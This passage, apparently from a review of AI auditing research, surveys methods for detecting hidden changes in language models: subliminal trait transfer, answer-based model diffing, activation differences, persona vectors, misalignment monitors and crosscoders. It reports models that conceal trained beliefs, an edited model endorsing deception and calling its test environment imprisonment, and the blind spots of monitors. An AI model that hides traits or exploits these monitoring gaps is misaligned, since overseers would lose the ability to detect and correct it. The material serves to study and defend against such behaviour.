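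The signal does not appear to have a meaning of its own. Neither people nor an LLM judge could reliably find the trait in the data. Models shown the same numbers in a prompt, rather than trained on them, did not acquire the preference. The effect usually disappeared when the teacher and student came from different starting models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass traits to each other, probably because they began from the same weights.

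A mathematical result helps to explain this. Suppose a teacher and student begin with identical weights, θ, and one small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ_T. If the student then takes a small step to imitate the teacher's outputs on any data at all, its own change, Δ_S, satisfies

Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never goes against the teacher's, and except in rare cases it goes at least partly in the same direction. If the teacher's step increased its preference for owls, the student's step will tend to increase the student's preference too, even when the data contains only numbers. The theorem covers one small step, so it does not predict how strong a trait will become after ten passes through 10,000 examples.

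A trait passed on through subliminal learning is hard to detect with a style test, because it may not affect most answers. A preference for owls shows when someone asks about favourite animals, but there is little reason to expect it to change the length or hedging of a recipe. The test might still detect that the student had been trained, but Cloud and colleagues did not report comparing this student's style with that of a student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers.

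Questions on the right subject may still miss a change in behaviour if they take the wrong form. When Cloud and colleagues had the student models write stories, the favoured animals appeared more often, but the effect was weaker and less consistent than with direct questions. When testing for misalignment, they added an instruction to write about nine more words, one per line, which made the questions resemble the number tasks from training. An auditor who did not know the format of the training data would have had no reason to add that instruction.

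## Comparing two models by their answers

An auditor often does not know which subject or form of question would expose a side effect. *Model diffing* methods search for differences between two models without a list of expected ones. Some need only the models' answers, so outside evaluators can use them on closed commercial models. A classifier trained on answers can also tell two models apart, but it does not explain how they differ. To explain the differences, *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* had language models describe each chat model's habits. Model diffing also tests whether such descriptions hold for new answers.

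Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, automated the side-by-side comparison of two chatbots' answers. GPT-4o read small batches of paired answers and proposed scales on which the two models differed, such as from formal to friendly. Two cheaper models then judged which answer in each pair ranked higher on each scale. In real conversations, these scores correctly identified whether an answer came from Llama-3-70b or from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus 80% of the time, compared with 72% for scores on ten general scales that GPT-4o wrote in advance. Llama's answers were funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics.

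Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's findings with those of an earlier study in which 200 people described how GPT-3.5's answers differed from human ones. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, including the formality and length of GPT-3.5's answers, but missed that GPT-3.5 sometimes made up facts, which can rarely be detected from wording alone.

### Proposing a difference and testing it blind

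Pope and colleagues designed a stricter procedure for comparing a model before and after a change. They first sort prompts into groups with related meanings, such as statements about wanting power, and have both versions answer the same prompts. GPT-5 then reads 20 answers from each version in one group and writes a *hypothesis*, a description of how they differ in no more than about 100 words. A cheaper model, the discriminator, receives the hypothesis, a new prompt and one version's answer to it. The discriminator is not told which version wrote the answer, and it rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the old version. It rates 80 to 400 answers per hypothesis, half from each version.

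If the hypothesis is right, answers from the old version should get higher scores. The *Mann–Whitney test* checks this using only the order of the scores. In an invented example, four old answers score 90, 75, 70 and 40, and four new ones score 60, 30, 25 and 10. The old answer scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, which is an AUC of 0.94. If the scores were unrelated to the version, all 70 ways of dividing them into two groups of four would be equally likely. Only two of those divisions put the old answer ahead in 15 or more pairs, so the probability of a result at least this strong by chance, called the *p-value*, is 2/70, or about 0.03.

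With many answers, the AUC of a useless hypothesis varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about

1 / √(3N)

where N is the total number of answers scored. That is 0.053 for 120 answers and 0.029 for 400, so larger tests can confirm weaker differences.

Testing many hypotheses creates another problem. Among 135 useless hypotheses, about seven would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Pope and colleagues therefore use the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which limits the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th of m with (i/m) × q, where q is the share of false discoveries the researcher will tolerate. The researcher finds the last p-value within its limit and accepts that hypothesis and all those above it. With five invented hypotheses and q at 5%, the result is:

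| Rank | p-value | Limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.05 | No |

The fourth hypothesis would have passed an ordinary test at the 5% level. The simplest correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests, would have kept only the first hypothesis.

Pope and colleagues told GPT-5 to focus more on content than on style or formatting, and to look for new differences once it had covered a theme, so that one widespread habit would not fill the list. The procedure therefore probably understates stylistic drift, and the number of accepted hypotheses does not measure how much a model's style has changed.

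### Recovering planted personas

To check that the procedure works, Pope and colleagues compared a Gemini model with a copy instructed to answer as one of 36 personas, such as a Buddhist, a narcissist or someone interested in acquiring power. For each persona, both models responded to statements about the other 35. For example, the copy with the Hindu persona referred to the Vedas and dharma when responding to a statement about same-sex attraction.

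An average of 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses for each persona passed the test, with an average AUC of 0.94. A separate LLM judged whether each hypothesis described the planted persona. At least one did in every run, and on average 65% of the groups of statements produced a hypothesis that did. The LLM's judgments matched those of two human raters 83% and 77% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 77% of the time.

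The recovery rate depended on the persona. Opposition to LGBTQ rights appeared in 10% of the groups, probably because the model tended not to express it, while a desire to influence the world appeared in 88%. The rate also depended on the prompts. Statements about wanting a large following exposed 95% of the personas, compared with 41% for politically conservative statements.

This is good evidence that the procedure can describe a change without prior information about it. But an instruction to answer as a Buddhist is a much more obvious change than most side effects of training, and it affects nearly every answer. The average AUCs in the audits of real changes were between 0.58 and 0.74.

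### Three audits of altered models

Pope and colleagues then audited three models that other methods had altered. Reasoning distillation trained Llama-3.1-8B on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Knowledge editing changed ten facts in Llama-3-8B by altering its weights directly. The third model was a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The prompts were statements about values and personality, the opening words of Wikipedia sentences (many of them about people), and questions from TruthfulQA. The table gives the average number of accepted hypotheses over three runs, with their average AUC in brackets:

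| Change | Persona statements (135 hypotheses) | Wikipedia openings (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 (0.74) | 25 (0.70) | 13 (0.71) |
| Ten factual edits | 41 (0.63) | 37 (0.71) | 13 (0.71) |
| Harry Potter unlearning | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

After distillation, the model kept to the subject, defined its terms and worked through questions step by step, even though the researchers had removed its separate reasoning text before the comparison. It also described itself as an AI, accepted human oversight and rejected harm more consistently. Pope and colleagues suggest that these attitudes came from DeepSeek's model, which had extensive training on human feedback. But the original Llama appears to have been a base model, so some of the differences may come from learning to behave like an assistant.

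This audit can also be used to compare how visible a change was with how far the model's stated positions moved. For each category of statement, Pope and colleagues measured how much the probability of answering "yes" rather than "no" changed. On statements against LGBTQ rights, the probability of agreeing fell by 0.32, and the hypothesis had an AUC of 0.73. On narcissistic statements, the probability of agreeing rose by only 0.04, but the AUC was 0.90, because the new version had started to analyse the statements step by step. Across all categories, the two measures were almost uncorrelated. A reader could therefore find the versions easiest to tell apart on subjects where the model's position had hardly changed.

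The ten factual edits worked as intended, raising accuracy on the edited questions from 36% to 98%. One edit, for example, made the model answer "Tirana", the capital of Albania, when asked where a man named Abel Seyler lived when he died. The edits also had the strangest side effects. When the edited model completed sentences about film and television actors, it often described them as exiles, political prisoners or winners of human-rights awards, with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. It also tended to answer personal statements with diagnoses and rating scales, perhaps because the edits had used a question format. The yes-or-no probabilities moved by only about 0.015 on average and showed almost none of these side effects.

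Pope and colleagues also report that the edited model more often endorsed dominance, treated deception as a means to good ends, and described a restricted test environment as imprisonment. This is the most direct evidence in the audits of an unintended change towards worse character, but it is weak. The hypotheses about deception and about escaping the test environment had AUCs of only 0.58, and the one about escape scored 0.49 on other groups of prompts, no better than guessing. By comparison, the hypothesis about a clinical tone in answers about neuroticism had an AUC of 0.73. The edited model also repeated and contradicted itself more, so some of the apparent endorsements may have been confused text.

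The unlearned model showed no confirmed differences on persona statements. On the Wikipedia openings, it more often left blanks, gave short or generic completions, and got facts wrong. None of the accepted hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter, so the procedure detected a side effect of the training but not its purpose.

The three rows of the table differ partly because the amount of testing differed. Pope and colleagues scored 400 answers for each hypothesis about unlearning, but 120 for distillation and 200 for the edits. An AUC of 0.59 is about three standard errors above chance with 400 answers, but fewer than two with 120, so the smaller test would probably have failed to confirm most of the ten differences. The zero on persona statements likewise means that any differences were too small or too scattered for this test to detect. Trained classifiers have recognised other unlearned models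 from answers on unrelated subjects.

### Common differences and rare ones

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, separated two properties that earlier studies had combined in one score. They had pairs of models answer 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, a language model listed differences between the two answers. The researchers then grouped similar differences and had a language model summarise each group as a hypothesis. An LLM judge tested the hypotheses on 500 further prompts by deciding which answer showed the behaviour more strongly, or that neither did. This gives two measures:

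frequency = prompts where the behaviour appears / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where the predicted model shows it more / prompts where it appears

The older score equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears in 10% of cases and always identifies the right model scores 0.1. A behaviour that appears in every case and identifies the right model 55% of the time also scores 0.1. An auditor looking for dangerous behaviour would care much more about the first behaviour.

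One experiment compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained on risky financial advice, a kind of training that causes emergent misalignment. The trained version's answers averaged 68.1 tokens, compared with 495.8 for the original. The hypothesis that the trained version wrote shorter answers applied to 82.6% of prompts and was 94.2% accurate. The hypothesis that it gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of prompts.

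That 3.4% is 17 prompts out of 500. Even with 17 correct judgments out of 17, the true accuracy could be as low as about 84%, at 95% confidence. The difference in frequency matters more. A test of answer length would have detected a change almost immediately, but short answers are harmless and may have been copied from the training examples. The harmful advice appeared in about one answer in 30, so a developer who read only the most common differences could have missed it.

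Another experiment compared the stable and preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The preview used more tables, headings and mathematical notation, and Google had not documented these changes. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the differences by searching the answers for the relevant symbols. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and typeset equations appeared in 5.2% and 11.1%. The judge found a difference in the use of tables on 11.4% of the test prompts, close to the rate expected from the search.

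A third experiment failed to find the behaviour researchers had hidden in a version of Gemma trained to assume that the user is a woman. This assumption is clear when someone asks what to wear to a wedding. The resulting hypotheses described shorter answers, repetition and invented facts, which were real side effects of the training, but none mentioned the assumption. A stylistic test would have correctly shown that the model had changed, but it would have drawn the auditor's attention away from the trained behaviour.

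Kempf and colleagues investigated why. An LLM rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to reveal the assumption. They collected 200 answers to each of these from both versions. Fewer than 7% of either version's answers assumed a female user, and the difference between the versions was not significant. Testing 513 better-chosen prompts gave the same result. The behaviour was real, but it rarely appeared in answers to these prompts.

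### Counts, features and sentences

The same change can look very different depending on how a method describes it. Counting tokens or characters is the most literal approach. The labelled features of a sparse autoencoder can describe patterns that no single word captures. A language model can describe the behaviour in ordinary sentences. Two of Kempf and colleagues' experiments illustrate the difference:

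| Description | New version of Gemini | Qwen after risky financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Tables in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7% | 68.1 tokens per answer, down from 495.8 |
| Features | More vertical bars and hyphens | More connecting words in sentences that encourage harm |
| Sentences | Uses tables to organise information | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice |

Counts are exact and take little computation, but someone has to know what to count. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, found candidates by looking for words in context that one model predicted better than another. They compared two pairs of models from the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 families. The models in each pair were almost equally good at predicting text on average, but these pairs had a larger number of specific differences than any other pairs tested, mostly in punctuation, spacing and formatting.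 To see whether the differences also appeared in the models' own writing, they counted eight strings in 500 texts from each of the two larger models. Six differed significantly in the predicted direction. Another, "morrow" (from the old spelling "to-morrow"), appeared in none of the texts. In a larger sample of 5,000 texts per model, Llama used it 20 times and OLMo never did.

Token probabilities contain more information than the finished text, but they do not necessarily lead to better descriptions of how two models differ. Kempf and colleagues looked for the positions where the two Gemini versions' predictions differed most, measured by the KL divergence divided by the sum of the versions' uncertainties. They then had both versions continue from those points. The continuations differed mainly in formatting, such as whether a heading used number signs or bold type. *Diff Mining* (2026),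 however, argues that small probability shifts across all the candidate tokens can reveal what a model was trained on, even in unrelated text and when the answers look unchanged. That approach needs access to the probabilities, which many commercial services restrict.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) pass the answers of two models through a third model and record which sparse autoencoder features each answer activates. The features whose frequency differs most between the two models become the candidate differences. The method therefore doesn't need access to the two models' own activations. It found larger differences than two methods based on language models alone, which cost two to eight times as much.

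This method can detect only differences that the autoencoder's features represent. Jiang and colleagues used an autoencoder with 65,536 features, about 4,000 of which have no label. They suggest this is because the company that released it removed many harmful features, which would leave a serious gap in a search for dangerous side effects. In the Qwen experiment, Kempf and colleagues' version of the method missed the sevenfold fall in answer length, which the sentence-based method clearly identified.

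Sentences are the easiest descriptions to act on, but they can leave out details. For example, the sentence-based method detected the preview's extra mathematical notation only indirectly. The two methods did about equally well on accuracy and frequency. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise concludes that the sentence-based method matches the feature-based one in many respects and finds more behavioural differences. An auditor can use sentences to suggest what changed and exact counts to confirm it, as Kempf and colleagues did with the tables.

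### Choosing the prompts

Comparing two models' answers reveals only the differences that the prompts bring out. The Harry Potter model looked unchanged on 135 groups of persona statements but altered on sentences from Wikipedia. An audit that used only the persona statements would have missed the model's errors and unfinished answers.

Prompts written to test for a particular behaviour would be more likely to reveal it. A list of questions about clothes and travel might have exposed Gemma's assumption about the user's sex. But an auditor would write such a list only after suspecting the assumption, and model diffing is supposed to help when the auditor suspects nothing. As a compromise, Pope and colleagues propose starting with varied prompts and then generating more of the kinds on which the two versions seem to differ.

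A system prompt can also change a model's style when the model itself hasn't changed. Jiang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to 2,000 programming tasks with and without a one-sentence system prompt stating that it was being evaluated. The prompt raised the share of answers with structured thinking by 19 percentage points, and the share with formal definitions in an academic tone by 18 points. If a company changed its system prompt and its model on the same day, an outside auditor could easily attribute the effect of one to the other.

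*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) takes the opposite approach and uses a fixed set of prompts with simple scoring rules, such as exact match. One person can repeat such a test cheaply on every new release. But the paper warns that changing a single word in a prompt can alter the results, and that published prompts can end up in the training data of later models. It recommends adding new prompts alongside the fixed ones.

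### Errors by the judges

The measured size of a change can depend heavily on which model is used as the discriminator. Pope and colleagues repeated their audits with two other discriminators. For the factual edits, the average number of accepted hypotheses per set of prompts was 29.3 with Qwen, 16.7 with GPT-5-nano and 14.0 with Gemini. With all three, distillation appeared to have changed the audited model most and unlearning least. The order of the audits is therefore more trustworthy than the exact counts.

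A judge can also be inconsistent. In the Gemma experiment, two answers recommended modest clothing in Morocco, "especially for women", but the judge labelled only one of them as assuming a female user. Comparing judges helps to identify such vague categories. Dunlap and colleagues measured agreement between their two judges with *Cohen's kappa*, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.90 for whether a mathematical solution used labelled steps, but only 0.32 for the use of personal pronouns. Pronouns are easy to count exactly, and Llama used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often as the models it was compared with. For a feature like this, a word count is cheaper and more reliable than a judge.

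Judging costs little for an occasional audit. Pope and colleagues paid about $0.09 per hypothesis, so the 200 hypotheses for one altered model cost roughly $18, excluding the cost of generating the answers. Most of the tokens went to the discriminator, which reads hundreds of answers for each hypothesis. Checking every small update this way would take longer and cost more than counting words.

### Several claims in one description

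A description that combines several claims can pass when only some of them are true, even if the judge is reliable. After the factual edits, one hypothesis was that the new version was more likely to treat deception as a means to good ends, and that it brought in religious and psychological ideas. If the discriminator recognised the new answers mainly by their religious language, the hypothesis could pass even if the model's treatment of deception had not changed. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure encourages such combinations, because each extra clue makes the two versions easier to tell apart. They split the hypotheses into separate themes in their final summaries but did not test the themes. An auditor could score each claim separately on new answers and keep only those that pass, though this would take more tests.

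This problem matters most when style and character might have changed together. If a description mentions both shorter answers and greater willingness to deceive, a high AUC may come entirely from the difference in length. The auditor could give the judge only answers of similar length, or first rewrite all the answers in the same style. If the judge could still identify the more deceptive version, style would be a less likely explanation for the high AUC.

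Another way to test a description is to see whether it helps someone predict what a model will do. *VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) tried this with small classifiers of tabular data, such as medical records, rather than with language models. One language model described how two classifiers differed. Another received the description and the first classifier's outputs, then predicted the second classifier's outputs on new data. For a pair of decision trees that disagreed on 20–25% of cases, its predictions were up to 80% accurate.

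That figure is less impressive than it looks, because copying the first classifier's output would be right 75–80% of the time. The cases where the two classifiers disagree are a better test, since copying always fails there. On one dataset, with a simpler kind of classifier, the best descriptions led to correct predictions in 64% of those cases. The same test would work for a description of a language model's new character. A reader would see the old version's answers to new prompts and predict where the new version would refuse, lie or give harmful advice. The auditor would score only the prompts on which the two versions behaved differently.

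## Comparing two models by their internal activations

Comparing answers can miss a change that few prompts bring out, such as the Gemma model's assumption that its user is a woman. A developer who has the weights of both versions can compare their activations instead. Narrow training often shifts the activations in nearly the same way on every text, even text unrelated to the training, and the shift can reveal what the training was about. But the shift is probably much harder to interpret in commercial models than in models that researchers have trained for experiments.

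### Subtracting one model's activations from the other's

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran fine-tuned models and their originals on the same 10,000 passages of web text. They used the first five tokens of each passage and a layer halfway through the network. For each token position j, they computed

δ_j = average of [h_new(x, j) − h_old(x, j)]

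where h is a model's list of activations and the average runs over the passages x. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, the models need to process only the first few tokens of each passage.

Averaging the difference between the two models' activations over many passages separates a constant shift from ordinary variation. Suppose one activation is 0.2, 0.9 and −0.4 on three passages in the old model, and 0.5, 1.2 and −0.1 on the same passages in the new one. The values vary a lot between passages, but the difference between the models is 0.3 each time. If training had changed this activation only on passages about medicine, the average difference over random web text would be close to zero.

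The difference is a list of up to several thousand numbers, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues interpreted in two ways. One method, Patchscope, turns the list into words. It inserts a scaled copy of the difference into the activations for a prompt that follows a pattern of repeated words, then records the model's most probable next tokens. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, these tokens included "culinary" and "masterful". At the most informative position, 20–80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data, depending on the model and its training.

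The other way is *steering*, which adds a multiple of the difference to the new model's activations while it writes:

h′ = h + α δ_j

The researchers made α as large as they could while keeping the text coherent. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model trained on risky financial advice wrote that "High-growth stocks help you earn big". A Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences wrote "a cozy cat coffee". Steering revealed this preference, which nobody could have found by reading the training data because it contained only numbers.

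### How much the difference reveals

Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested 33 models. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had emergent misalignment, six were trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the cat lover. An agent based on GPT-5 received the top tokens and some steered answers for each model and tried to work out the subject of its training. A comparison agent received only unsteered answers to the same prompts. Some agents could also send further prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. An LLM then graded each agent's description from 1 to 5, with a 2 for roughly the right subject and higher grades for specific details.

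| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and 5 further prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 further prompts | 39% | 1% |

The activation results were therefore far more useful than 50 extra prompts. But a grade of 2 is a low standard, since an agent could get it for a misaligned model by recognising either the subject or the bad advice.

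In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reran the method on three models with emergent misalignment. The method's average grade was 3.55, compared with 1.80 for an agent that could only send up to five prompts to both models. The method's grades ranged from 2.93 for the model trained on bad medical advice to 4.20 for the one trained on risky financial advice.

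Another method tested was a *natural language autoencoder*, a pair of networks trained to describe activations in sentences and reconstruct them from those descriptions. It averaged 2.67. Its descriptions usually opened with a genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and mentioned the subject of the training only in passing. The agent that read them took these recurring phrases for the main finding and rarely mentioned the misalignment. Style can therefore distract an auditor from a more important change even when the auditor examines the model's activations.

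### Why narrow test models are so easy to read

Minder, Dumas and colleagues think the constant shift is a form of *overfitting*, in which a model adapts too closely to its training examples. If every example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes whatever the text is about. To test this, they replaced the part of the new model's activations along δ with the corresponding part of the old model's. This made three small models worse at predicting their training documents. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary web text, as overfitting would imply, but the result for the third was unclear.

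Mixing ordinary data into the training weakened the shift. The researchers kept 40,000 training documents and added varying amounts of web text. Adding just 4,000 passages made the traces much harder to read, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade never exceeded 2. One Llama model also learned the false facts less well, so part of the improvement may reflect less effective training.

Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace. Minder, Dumas and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained test models may be poor stand-ins for commercial models, which are trained on far more varied data. A method that works well on the test models could fail on commercial ones.

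The same problem affects tests of style. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 small Gemma models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules when answering "yes" or "no" to questions about buying a car. An LLM that had seen a few examples could distinguish these models' solutions to maths problems from the original model's about 77% of the time. Wang and colleagues then used DPO to train new copies to follow the same rules, and the LLM's accuracy fell to 53–58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both sets of models had learned the same behaviour, so most of the difference the LLM detected in the first set came from the training method. A style test that performed well on the first set could be nearly useless on the second.

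Mixing in ordinary data does not solve this problem, because the added data has a style of its own. Wang and colleagues also trained Llama models to give biased answers to medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. The original model used bullet lists in 1.5% of its maths solutions, and models trained on the biased answers alone used them in 2.4%. Adding chat data with many lists raised this to 11.1%, while adding a different collection of chat data lowered it to 0.2%. Models trained only on chat data were about as easy to tell from the original as models trained on the mixture. A style test developed on models trained on a mixture therefore needs a comparison copy trained only on the added data.

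*Diff Mining* works better with mixed training data. It lists the candidate tokens whose scores training raised most often on unrelated text. It found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture tested, up to two parts of web text for each part of training data. One test used a Llama model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they like recipes with chocolate, and then trained to conceal them. The list included "chocolate" and other tokens related to about a third of the beliefs. In a different model, one group of raised tokens was almost entirely word fragments in capital letters, a purely stylistic trace of the headings in the training documents.

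### Persona vectors

To establish whether training changed a model's character, which the subject of the training alone does not show, researchers can look for movement along a *persona vector*, a direction in the activations associated with a trait. Runjin Chen and others introduced the method in 2025. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how they compared a model's activations when it was prompted to show a trait and when it was prompted to suppress it. They did this for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The vectors predicted how narrow training would change a model's personality, and steering along them could cause or suppress those changes. Lambert notes that the process can run automatically from a short description of a trait.

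Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used a similar method to monitor models as they were being trained. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility, which is a willingness to accept correction. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and combined each with 30 questions. If m⁺ and m⁻ are the average activations for the two sets of prompts, the direction is

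d = (m⁺ − m⁻) / ‖m⁺ − m⁻‖

Every ten training steps, they gave the model 115 prompts that did not mention the traits and averaged its activations just before it answered. With h̄₀ as the average before training and h̄ₖ as the average at checkpoint k, the movement along the trait is

Δs = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · d

Suppose a model has only two activations and d is (0.6, 0.8). If training moves the average from (1, 2) to (2, 1), then Δs is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The average has moved a distance of about 1.4, but nearly all of that movement is unrelated to the trait.

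Nghiem and colleagues used some training runs to learn how the seven movements relate to the share of misaligned answers, then tested the monitor on runs with other data. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6% of its answers to be misaligned. Of the 468 checkpoints from four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of these and raised five false alarms, with an AUC of 0.989. Simpler measures did worse:

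| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along an "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Nghiem and colleagues also tried seven directions that mostly concern style: verbosity, formality, technicality, humour, concreteness, warmth and creativity. A monitor based on these missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, only slightly better than the 43.9% for random directions. This is close to a direct comparison of style and character as warning signs, and style did badly. However, they measured style through activations, so the result does not show how well counting words or hedges would have worked.

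The main test was also easier than it looks, because all the runs that stayed harmless used number sequences, which barely moved the models' activations. A second experiment gives better evidence that the monitor can separate harmful from harmless training. The researchers trained models on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones. In Llama, the safe answers moved the model's activations 72% as far as the dangerous ones did, but the monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment.

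The monitor usually raised the alarm at the same checkpoint where the misaligned answers crossed the threshold, so it provided little advance warning. It also depended heavily on the runs used to calibrate it. It missed every dangerous checkpoint of a larger Qwen model before it was recalibrated on that model, and 16.4% of them afterward. It was unreliable on models that were already misaligned when training began.

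### What a named direction means

A direction's name is an interpretation of the prompts that produced it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) divided the answers behind an "evil" vector into types, such as harm done for pleasure and harm done as a means to an end. The mix of types changed during pretraining, so two models could move equally far along the "evil" direction while becoming harmful in different ways.

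A direction can also help detect dangerous checkpoints without measuring the trait it is named after. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints when it used the honesty direction alone. This does not show that the models had become dishonest, because the seven directions overlap and harmful training moved the models along several of them. The monitor's accuracy also depends on how the prompts are worded. After GPT-4.1 paraphrased them, the full monitor's miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8% at the same threshold.

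Misreading a direction can make an audit worse. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, an agent investigated a medical model trained to choose aggressive treatments for young patients. The agent noticed the preference for aggressive treatment from the model's ordinary answers. When it tried again with extra answers steered along an "honesty" direction, one of them mentioned lithium, although the patient in the question was taking a different drug. The agent suspected a bias towards lithium for bipolar disorder and never tested the effect of age. The agent's average grade fell from 3.11 to 1.00, the lowest possible.

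### Crosscoders

Persona vectors require a list of traits, so they can miss a change nobody thought of. A *crosscoder*, which needs no list, extends the sparse autoencoder to two models by learning one set of features that can reconstruct the activations of both. Features that help reconstruct only one model's activations may reflect a difference between the models.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) applied this method to models with different architectures, whose activations cannot simply be subtracted. Because an ordinary crosscoder tends to favour shared features, the study reserved some features for each model. It found a feature in Qwen3-8B for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The model normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a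 more truthful answer. The study also found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers had expected such political features from earlier work, but they also found an unexpected feature in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for refusing requests on copyright grounds. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The discovery of this feature is good evidence that a crosscoder can find differences nobody was looking for.

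Most features that seemed to belong to only one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so a person or another model has to check them. The results also varied across the crosscoder's five training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and narrower features, such as one for China's position on Taiwan, in only two or three. Even when a feature is unique to Qwen, Llama may still have the concept but represent it differently.

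Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update before release. This is plausible but untested. Their method can struggle to compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself, which is the comparison OpenAI would have needed.

### Activations compared with text

Activations can reveal a change that is almost invisible in prose, as they did for Zephyr after RMU. The reverse happened with the car-buying models whose training data included web text. An LLM could recognise their maths solutions at least 96% of the time, but at most about 3% of the tokens read from their activation differences related to the hidden rules, so the activation method revealed almost nothing about why the models had changed.

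The choice of prompts affects comparisons of activations as well as comparisons of text. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that training a model to hide a secret word shifted its activations about three to five times as much on questions about the word as on neutral prompts, depending on the model. The medical biases are an extreme case because they apply only to certain patients. On random web text, an average of only about 1% of the tokens read from those models' activations were relevant to the bias.

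The medical models' written reasoning was sometimes more informative. When a model gave the biased answer, its reasoning used the patient's race 79% of the time for the race bias, but used age only 9% of the time for the age bias. An auditor who read the reasoning would probably notice the race bias but could easily miss the age bias.

Outside evaluators without the weights can compare only the two models' text, while a developer can also compare their activations. If the two comparisons disagree, as internal readings and answers sometimes do, the developer needs to test the models' behaviour further to find out which is right.

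## Measuring drift with controls, known doses and error bars

A test that finds no change in a model's behaviour means little unless the developer knows how large a change it could have missed. Few studies of drift report this. Kaplan built a behavioural test that reports it, and tried the test on models that had received known amounts of harmful training. The test uses an LLM judge to label conduct, not style, but most of its design would carry over to a careful test of style.

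### Questions, doses and comparison copies

Kaplan tested two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no such phase. The questions came in three sets, called *batteries*. The first tests self-interest by checking whether the model declines resources, access or influence that its task doesn't need. The second tests whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. Both have 30 questions, each with six paraphrases. The third has 35 clearly harmful requests from a standard benchmark.

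A larger Llama model labelled each answer as aligned or not. Drift is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of aligned answers from two versions of a model. An answer that hedged about taking extra resources counted as not aligned, so a model that had only started to hedge more would also appear to drift.

To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned copies of each model on 6,000 medical questions and answers. The share of subtly harmful answers, called the *dose*, ranged from 0% to 100%, and the remaining answers were correct. Every copy received the same questions and the same amount of training. The main comparisons used the 0% copy as the reference because training on correct answers also has effects, such as lowering Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 19 points.

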